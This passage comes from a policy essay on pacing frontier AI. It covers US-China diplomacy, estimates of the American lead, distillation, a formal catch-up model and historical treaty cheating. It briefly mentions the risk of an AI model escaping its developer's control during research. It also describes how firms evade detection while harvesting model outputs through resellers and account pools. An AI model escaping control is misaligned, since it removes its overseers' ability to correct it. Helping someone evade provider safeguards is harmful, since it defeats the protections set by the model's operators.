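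Other Chinese statements come closer to supporting restraint. At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would lead to an obvious but neglected disaster. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes this among several official remarks. Chinese diplomats have even raised the idea of "pausing" AI development, according to *MAD problem*. In April 2026, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, another prominent AI safety expert, told an audience at the US Capitol that the world should regulate AI and perhaps slow it down.

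When American officials have tried to discuss details, China has been less forthcoming. In 2024 the United States sent technical experts and senior security officials to talks in Geneva, while China sent political officials. According to people familiar with the talks, the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls. That November Biden and Xi did agree not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes this agreement as the most significant result of the two countries' AI diplomacy up to then.

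China's official reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile but not very informative. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Brussels Times reported that the state-run Global Times called the plan a Cold War playbook. Zhao notes that the spokesman was responding to Amodei's description of China rather than to any particular method of pacing.

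### The summits of 2026

Xi visited Washington for three days in late September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session in November. They announced no limit on frontier AI and no way of checking each other's work. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump told journalists the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said he didn't want to open American AI up to China while the United States was ahead.

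Xi didn't agree to a slowdown either, although he spoke of keeping AI under human control. It is unfair to cite the summit as proof that China blocks restraint, because Trump publicly ruled out a slowdown, so Xi never had to say whether he would accept one.

On 10 November Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. This would go further than the incident channel because each side might learn how the other tests its models, though neither would have to act on what it learned.

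Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. When an interviewer asked how this fitted with winning the race, Bessent replied that the two were very different and that the United States must stay ahead. Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

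The military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA noted. Unless the governments write it down and define a "major" action, it will be hard to tell whether either has broken it. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why Beijing might refuse a freeze

A freeze could lock China into second place. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. They also remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese observers think Washington proposes guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large.

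Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators on the September summit said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Dodge and Hochberg similarly think China wants arms control because it is behind. If each side takes the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness, asking for talks will make the other side less willing to compromise.

China may also expect cheaper power and easier construction to give it an advantage later, which would leave it little reason to stop now. The Brussels Times argues that China is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

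The RAND model illustrates how much this expectation matters. When the two countries are evenly matched, both prefer joint caution to joint racing if racing has any shared cost. But suppose China thinks it has a 40% chance of reaching AGI first if both countries race, and a 20% chance if both slow down, because the American lead would persist. With winning worth 10 and losing worth 2, as before, joint caution is worth 3.6 to China, and joint racing is worth 5.2 minus the shared cost. China would then prefer joint caution only if it put the shared cost above 1.6.

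If China instead expected chip controls to leave it further behind every year, a freeze would appeal to it even if it saw no danger in AI. So its interest in a freeze depends partly on whether it expects the gap to shrink or grow.

Whether China would accept a limit also depends on its type. If both countries slow down by the same amount, the United States keeps its lead. A ceiling on how capable models may be, such as a ban on superintelligence, would stop the United States first and let China catch up. A ceiling should therefore be easier for China to accept than an equal slowdown, and harder for the United States.

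Any agreement would also need verification. Chatham House, a British think tank, says China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. "Cannot" may be too strong, since China already lets international inspectors into some of its civilian nuclear facilities. But a rival would gain far more from stolen weights than from inspecting a power station, so China has reason to be cautious, as would the United States.

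### Does China cheat?

China's trade record, on which Dodge and Hochberg rely, includes broken commitments. In a January 2020 deal, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought only about 57% of the total it had committed to, less than if it had kept importing at the level from before the trade war. The pandemic and unrealistic targets may explain part of the shortfall. The shortfall was also public, because both countries publish trade figures. The case shows that China may let a costly promise lapse, which is different from hiding a violation.

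A better comparison for AI is the agreement on commercial cyber theft that Obama and Xi reached in September 2015, because hacking is easy to hide and deny. Each promised that his government would not steal trade secrets online to benefit its companies, or knowingly help others do so. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage or provide for inspections.

The following June the security firm FireEye reported that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. American prosecutors had just charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. The Obama administration also threatened sanctions shortly before the 2015 summit. The agreement may have prolonged the decline but can't have started it. Some hackers may also have become better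 at hiding.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, although attacks had dropped dramatically after 2015. A month later, American prosecutors charged two hackers they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied wrongdoing. By then the two countries were in a trade war.

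The quiet years and the events of 2018 suggest that China neither always cheats nor always keeps its agreements. Most likely, it held back while hacking could bring sanctions and damage relations, then became less careful once relations were bad anyway. That is a bad sign for an AI agreement without penalties, especially one that has to survive a crisis over Taiwan. But it also contradicts Dodge and Hochberg's view that the Party would make sure from the start that nobody in China obeyed.

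Cheating can also happen without the national government's approval. Chinese factories illegally made the ozone-destroying gas CFC-11 after China had committed to ending its production under the Montreal Protocol. A local government that depends on an AI company for growth and prestige could shield it from Beijing's inspectors. An agreement would therefore need a way to detect local cheating even if Xi sincerely intended to comply.

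### American promises

Beijing has grounds to doubt American promises too. China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed the sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. A Chinese official considering limits on a strategic technology in exchange for American promises would surely think of this case.

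Chatham House also cites the American withdrawals from climate accords and the World Health Organization. A formal treaty might not help much, because presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. In both cases the United States used the treaty's exit clause instead of cheating, which at least gave the other side some warning.

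The harm done by leaving an agreement depends on what the other side has already given up. When Washington left the nuclear deal, Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and needed years to rebuild its stock. Chinese AI developers that paused would still have their chips and staff, so China could resume fairly quickly if Washington left an AI agreement.

China is an unreliable partner in talks as well. It ended climate discussions with the United States in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. An AI dialogue could end the same way.

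### Known and inferred intentions

In its public plans and regulations, the Chinese government currently mostly asks its companies and officials to put AI to use. These documents can't rule out a secret programme. They also don't show whether Xi privately expects superintelligence, or how many of the advisers who doubted AGI in 2025 still doubt it after the advances of 2026.

The claim that China would reject mutual restraint is inferred from its interests and its reaction to a plan partly designed to keep it behind, and the claim that it would cheat from agreements on other subjects. Both are reasonable guesses, but neither has been tested directly, because no American government has offered to limit its own frontier AI if China did the same. Trump's refusal in September made such an offer less likely, and China gives up little by calling for human control of AI as long as nobody asks it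 to accept a limit.

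## If the United States slowed down alone, would China overtake it?

Without an agreement, the United States could still slow down by itself, but Amodei thinks it can do so only by as much as it is ahead of China.

Epoch AI measures the American lead with an index that combines many benchmark scores. For each day since 2023, it calculates how long American models had been ahead of the best Chinese score to date. The widest gap was 14 months, between GPT-4 and the first Chinese model to beat it, which came out in May 2024. The narrowest was four months and the average was seven, in data through the end of 2025.

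More recent estimates are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found the leading downloadable Chinese models of 2026 about equal to American models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months. A joint assessment by the American and British governments put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could widen to nine months because Washington was making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips and American labs were making distillation harder.

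The gap looks much smaller on some measures. Stanford put it at 2.7% in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). That is the difference between ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. A percentage of a rating means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, but that doesn't show who leads on the hardest tasks. Rankings also favor the most recently released models. Kimi K3 was third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

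Release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. A December 2026 article in ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate of the lead from seven months to nine.

All these figures measure how long ago the United States was where China is now, which the blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the backward-looking gap. A slowdown raises the forward-looking question of how long China would need to reach the current American level. The two periods are equal only if China could repeat the last seven months of American progress in seven months, even though it would have less and less to copy as it caught up.

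### Own research and diffusion

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways for a lab with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods itself, copying the leader's, or training on the output of the leader's models. The last two are forms of diffusion, and they help a lab catch up but can't put it ahead.

Labs with fewer chips find it harder to do their own research, because labs use most of their compute for experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Copying another lab's methods can be quick, though. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release. But the leader can copy the follower too, especially when the follower publishes its models, and a lab that learns a new method still needs perhaps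 three months to train a model with it.

Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, since the leader has no better model to learn from. American firms now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese lab can acquire some of the skills this produces by training its own model on the American models' answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

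Chinese labs do this to American models on a large scale. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that three American security agencies named six firms in September 2026 and described how they avoid detection. The firms buy access through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and spread the requests over pools of premium accounts.

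Analysts dispute how much of China's progress distillation explains. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that American output gives a model's reasoning a good start but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Epoch AI notes that a lab probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but does not eliminate it.

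The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how many months distillation helps Chinese labs catch up. According to ChinaTalk's account of the calculation, the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute, this alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. Partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

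80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth about 3¼ months, so recovering 6.5 months is like doubling compute twice.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the measured gap, which supports the estimate somewhat, although the evidence behind it is thin. ChinaTalk suspects that diffusion as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because Chinese labs also steal secrets, hear about promising techniques and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. This is hard to reconcile with its two-month correction for unreleased models. If China is nine months behind and compute alone would put it 13 months behind, diffusion recovers only four months. Both adjustments can be right only if the American advantage in compute is worth more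 than 13 months.

### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. The government could limit what goes into AI development, for instance by restricting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. Or it could let labs keep building but make them test new models for longer before releasing them.

People may overestimate how much limiting compute would slow progress because they assume that half the compute means half the progress. On IFP's figures, American labs that gave up half their compute would lose about 3.25 months, or half their present lead. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, and China would in theory catch up. In practice, some lead would probably remain, because a lab learns little by distilling a model that is hardly better than its own. ChinaTalk similarly expects that limits on inputs would take away a sizable part of the United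 States' lead, but probably not all of it.

That calculation doesn't cover a limit on automated research. Such a limit could set the United States back much further if AI is about to speed up its own development, and we can't use past trends in compute to estimate how much.

Delaying releases may not shrink the American lead. If American labs kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six more months to distil it. If distillation and similar copying speed China up by about six months, Chinese models would be delayed by roughly as much as American releases. The gap between released models would then stay about the same, and the gap including unreleased models might even widen.

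However, as ChinaTalk points out, delaying releases isn't pacing, because American capabilities keep growing at the same rate inside the labs. A delay helps prevent criminals from misusing a model, but does much less to protect against a model that escapes control while its developer is using it for research. A delay would also slow China less if distillation had already become difficult. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around these defences.

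### How long would a halted leader stay ahead?

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the extreme case in which the leader stops completely. Each month, the follower gains a certain amount from its own research and a fixed share of the remaining gap from diffusion, so the gain from diffusion shrinks as the follower catches up.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the leader advances 5 points a month and is 30 points ahead, which is a six-month lead. The follower keeps pace by gaining 1 point a month from its own research and 4 from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower closes about 21 points of the gap in the first six months. By then diffusion adds only a little over 1 point a month, so the last 9 points take another six months.

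In general, if a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, G is the gap and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

In the example, a is 1, G is 30 and δ is 2/15, which gives 12 months. A follower that learned nothing from the leader and still kept pace would need only six months.

Gan's full model also allows for growing compute and for AI that speeds up research. It assumes that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to find that the follower would have to get 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. The simpler formula gives a share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

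The compute gap offers a rough check. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. With a sixteenth of the compute, Chinese labs alone would advance at about a quarter of the American pace, so diffusion would have to supply the other three quarters for them to keep up. For a six-month lead, the formula then gives about 11 months. This is only partial confirmation because it uses Gan's assumption about how compute affects progress, but it doesn't rely on the AI Futures Project's 12 months.

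A leader that slows down can stay ahead for longer than one that stops. The follower overtakes it only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research. In the example, if the leader slowed from 5 points a month to 2, its lead would shrink towards 7.5 points but never disappear. The leader could not halt for as long later, though, because the follower could close a gap of 7.5 points in about five months instead of 12.

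In Gan's calibration, the leader needs to put less than 1% of its compute into capability research to stay ahead, compared with 50% at full speed. That seems too optimistic, and it depends heavily on Gan's assumption that the follower's own research moves at 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months if the leader halted, even if it started six months behind.

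### Slowing down at the wrong moment

Even if the leader stays ahead, a racing follower can cause a disaster of its own. Gan models the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and, with a single developer, carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Using powerful AI systems and training stronger ones are both dangerous, but safety research reduces both dangers. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

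On these assumptions, unilateral restraint is far from futile. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as when both pause for a year (27%).

But in the model, two kinds of domestic limit make the world less safe when the follower is racing, even though they lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe. One caps the risk that a developer may take in any month. The other delays the use of new AI models in research and development, much like the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposed.

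This happens because both rules slow the leader mostly in the second half of the capability range, which holds three quarters of the danger and which a leader at full speed crosses in about three months. The follower can then catch up while AI is at its most dangerous, leaving two very capable programmes, one with less knowledge of safety. Rules that reserve a minimum amount of compute, presumably for safety work, avoid this problem by spreading the delay over the whole period. Reducing the follower's access to the leader's ideas, or slowing the follower's own research, also gives the leader more time.

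Gan says these inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. Nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near 75%, or whether so much of the danger comes at the end. The 29% figure also holds only if the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to intervene against the other. Without this assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even when both countries pause for two years, because the follower still completes its own risky programme afterwards. So the model can't show that Amodei's proposed wait would backfire, but it does give a reason to worry about rules that have little effect early on and then slow only the more careful country near the end.

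### Six weeks at one company

Anthropic's six-week training delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, is a small example of unilateral restraint. It postpones the training run to January at the earliest, while smaller-scale research continues. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length.

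One would expect a small effect when a single company holds back. If OpenAI or Google was going to reach a dangerous capability before Anthropic or shortly after it, a delay at Anthropic barely changes when someone first reaches it. Anthropic's researchers can also use the six weeks to prepare a better training run.

This supports the unilateral version of the futility argument for single companies. But if a six-week delay at one leading company postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it can hardly let China overtake the United States.

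The estimate is of little use for judging a national limit, which would also bind Anthropic's American competitors. It may also leave out some of what the company hoped to achieve. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and better security would reduce diffusion by making its models harder to steal. Competitors might follow its example, though they would have little time to do so during a six-week delay.

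### Reasons to expect China to move faster

Chinese labs are good at training capable models with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for o1, its first reasoning model, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Such savings help China overtake the United States only if American labs can't copy them, and DeepSeek publishes its methods. R1 also came after OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked. The American security agencies say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the real cost of data it obtained by distillation.

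Some Chinese developers are trying to depend less on American models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told its AI division to stop distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leader. If other labs follow, China may progress more slowly for a while, but labs that rely on their own research can keep advancing when the leader stops. American defences against distillation could also force Chinese labs to build up their own research. These defences widen the American lead now, but they may shorten the time the United States could safely halt with a lead of any given size.

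China also added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times as much as the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. This extra power matters less while chips are the tighter constraint. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. Electricity would become a bigger advantage if a slowdown lasted long enough for China to fix its chip industry. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about later years.

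Chinese companies also get American chips through smuggling and renting. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. Renting is a bigger source than smuggling, and for a long time it was legal. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

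IFP's figure of 16 to 1 already includes compute that Chinese labs rent abroad, but a large hidden stock of smuggled chips would be a reason to revise it. Governments can restrict both renting and smuggling. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Tom's Hardware also reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

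The most serious counter-evidence comes from coding. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. Weeks later, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is where China is closest to the United States and where it has copied the most. About 13 million of the 16 million Chinese exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February came from a MiniMax campaign aimed at agentic coding.

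American labs will find it hard to stop this. They can hide a model's reasoning, but a programmer who uses the model has to see the code it writes and the commands it runs. Chinese labs can train on those, test which code works, and continue with their own reinforcement learning.

AI research is mostly software work, so a country close behind in coding could use its models to speed up its own research. The average gap of seven months may overstate the American lead in the skill that matters most for overtaking. But automated researchers also need chips to run on and to test their ideas, so the United States would probably gain more from the same coding ability.

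### How long could a slowdown last?

Gan's simpler formula gives the time, in months, that China would need to catch the United States after a complete halt. The answer depends on the size of the lead and on how much of China's progress comes from diffusion:

| Current lead | No diffusion | Half from diffusion | Four fifths from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 7 months | 7 | 10 | 14 |
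| 9 months | 9 | 12.5 | 18 |

The four-month row is closest to the pessimistic view of coding, and the nine-month row includes unreleased models. With the average lead, the United States could probably halt for between seven months and a little over a year before China caught up. Researchers at MIRI estimated about six months, which is close to the formula's result for a six-month lead and no diffusion. The formula also leaves out the growth of Chinese compute, which would shorten these times, especially the longer ones.

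After that, the unilateral version of the futility argument holds if the aim is to stay ahead of China. It holds sooner if the aim is to keep a minimum lead, say for military reasons, because most of the gap closes early in a halt. It may never hold for a moderate slowdown. If American labs gave up half their compute but kept adding chips as fast as China, IFP's figures suggest they could stay about three months ahead for as long as the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same.

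The United States could also try to widen its lead first. Anthropic says acting against distillation and chip-control evasion could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. But Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that Washington would then feel free to slow down. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that none of the people Qian asked there had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough. Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". A government that thinks this way won't give up even one month of its lead unless it believes the safety work done in that month is worth more.

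## What happened when states cheated on earlier agreements?

An agreement with China could let the United States slow down for longer than it could alone, but only while China kept to it. Opponents of AI treaties say that, judging by history, China probably wouldn't. Dodge and Hochberg, for example, cite German cheating before the Second World War and Soviet cheating during the Cold War.

States have cheated on earlier agreements, but a treaty that one party breaks can still leave the others better off than no treaty. Whether it does depends on how long the cheating stays hidden, what the cheater gains, and what the others gave up by complying.

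### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and production of germ weapons, is the case that best supports the futility argument. Britain's draft provided for verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the Soviet programme.

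The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since about 1928. Its leaders decided in about 1972 to develop a second generation of them using genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The programme grew to five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, many of them part of a supposedly civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The programme's scientists tried, among other things, to make anthrax and plague bacteria that resist antibiotics.

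Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had no proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations complained six or seven times and got denials. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the Soviet programme's institutes, defected. He revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, though Russian officials have since resumed denying it.

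American restraint may have made cheating more attractive. The United States had publicly given up its germ weapons in 1969, and the University of Maryland lists the chance of a unilateral advantage among the Soviet motives. Another motive was to modernise Soviet biology, which was backward. Zilinskas describes biologists who used the military to get genetic engineering into the country's laboratories. The KGB also told scientists that the Americans were cheating. Until 1971 American agencies had fed the Soviets false reports of a secret US programme, although no available Politburo document mentions these reports.

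The programme was huge but produced surprisingly little that the Soviet armed forces could use. They stockpiled only the older generation of germs, and the engineered ones were not ready until around 1990. They had bombs and spray tanks for medium-range aircraft but apparently no working long-range missile for germ weapons. Historians still don't know whom they meant to attack.

The United States lost very little by joining the convention, because it had already decided it didn't need these weapons. It would have been much worse off if it had given up something valuable and then spent 17 years not knowing that its rival had kept it.

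The Politburo's plans in 1986 suggest that inspections would have helped. By November of that year, it was planning to destroy the stockpiles because talks on a separate chemical weapons ban had led it to expect foreign inspectors. The military and Biopreparat kept obtaining extensions, and advanced research continued. Still, the prospect of inspections seems to have had more effect than the unverified promise had in 14 years.

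The United States and Britain did not respond firmly when they discovered the Soviet cheating. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they didn't want to weaken him, and later took a similar approach with Boris Yeltsin. Western experts visited some sites between 1991 and 1994, but the Russian military blocked further visits. In 2001 the United States itself rejected a draft agreement on verification.

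### German rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or an air force. Germany got around these limits partly with the help of the Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty. In the 1920s, German and Soviet units trained together at a site on the Volga, where they practised with chemical weapons, as Zilinskas mentions.

This secret work gave Germany experience and designs, but not a large army. Most of the rearmament came after Hitler took power in 1933, and he announced it in 1935. France and Britain were still stronger and had time to act, but did nothing effective. Verification could not have prevented the catastrophe that followed, because the other powers already knew Germany was rearming.

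It is less clear that the Treaty of Versailles itself did the damage. It restricted Germany's arms but not the victors', so Britain and France didn't fall behind by obeying it. Without the treaty, Germany could have rearmed a decade earlier.

### Nuclear tests

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty and no inspections. A year later President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume unless the West did.

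In late August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded more than 50 devices in just over two months, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. It must have prepared many of these tests while the talks were still going on. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but didn't resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, which gave the Soviet Union a head start of several months. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

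This is a less clear-cut example of cheating than it looks, because Eisenhower had already ended the American commitment. Moscow could also point to France, which had stayed out of the pause and tested its first bombs in 1960 and 1961. The pause had spared all three powers almost three years of each other's tests and fallout. But the episode does show how a government can use a pause to prepare for its end.

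Two years later the same three governments signed a treaty that lasted. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. A column in The New Indian Express says the treaty "banned only what could be seen". Negotiators had failed to agree on the inspections a complete ban would have needed. The Soviet Union would accept at most three a year, and the United States wanted at least seven.

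The American military chiefs also made their support conditional on the United States staying ready to resume atmospheric tests. They had learned from 1961 that a country's threat to respond is more effective if it can act quickly.

The three signatories never resumed testing in the atmosphere, although their underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. These tests caused real contamination, but much less than the superpowers' tests had, so the treaty was worth having. But it did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out about two thirds of its nuclear tests after 1963.

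### Banned gas from eastern China

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to end production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. One of these gases, CFC-11, had been a common ingredient in insulating foam.

Once production stops, old foam keeps leaking CFC-11, but less each year, so the amount in the air should fall faster and faster. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that it was falling about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although unusual air circulation might explain up to half of the increase.

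The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which suggested a source in the north. In Hawaii, high CFC-11 readings had begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

Rigby, Park and colleagues narrowed the search with measurements from one station in South Korea and another in Japan (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019). They used weather data to work out where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase.

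Meanwhile, investigators had gone to the factories, and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA)'s *Blowing It* (2018) gave evidence against 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces. Some admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam, according to IIR's *Illegal production and use of CFC-11 in China*. The Chinese authorities then found illegal production themselves, and an industry association called on companies to boycott the gas, according to EIA's *China Takes Action on Illegal CFC-11 Production and Use Following EIA Report*.

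NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the emissions before, during and after the violation, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world: 2014–2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The cheating went on for about five years before anyone exposed it, and emissions were back to their old level about a year later. Publicity may not be the only reason they fell, because production in eastern China seems to have started falling in 2017 or 2018, possibly before the first paper came out.

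The violation did little damage compared with the cuts in emissions that came before it. Montzka and colleagues estimate that CFC-11 emissions had fallen from about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to 54,000 before the violation, which reversed less than 5% of that fall. NOAA expects the episode to add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere from long-lived gases.

Scientists never located the source of the remaining increase, because large parts of the world have too few monitoring stations. The treaty's members have since taken steps to add more, according to the University of Bristol.

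This case is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a strategic technology, because the cheats were factories trying to save money on foam and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s; today, nine have them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards giving theirs up. By 2007, 188 of the 192 United Nations members had signed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race*.

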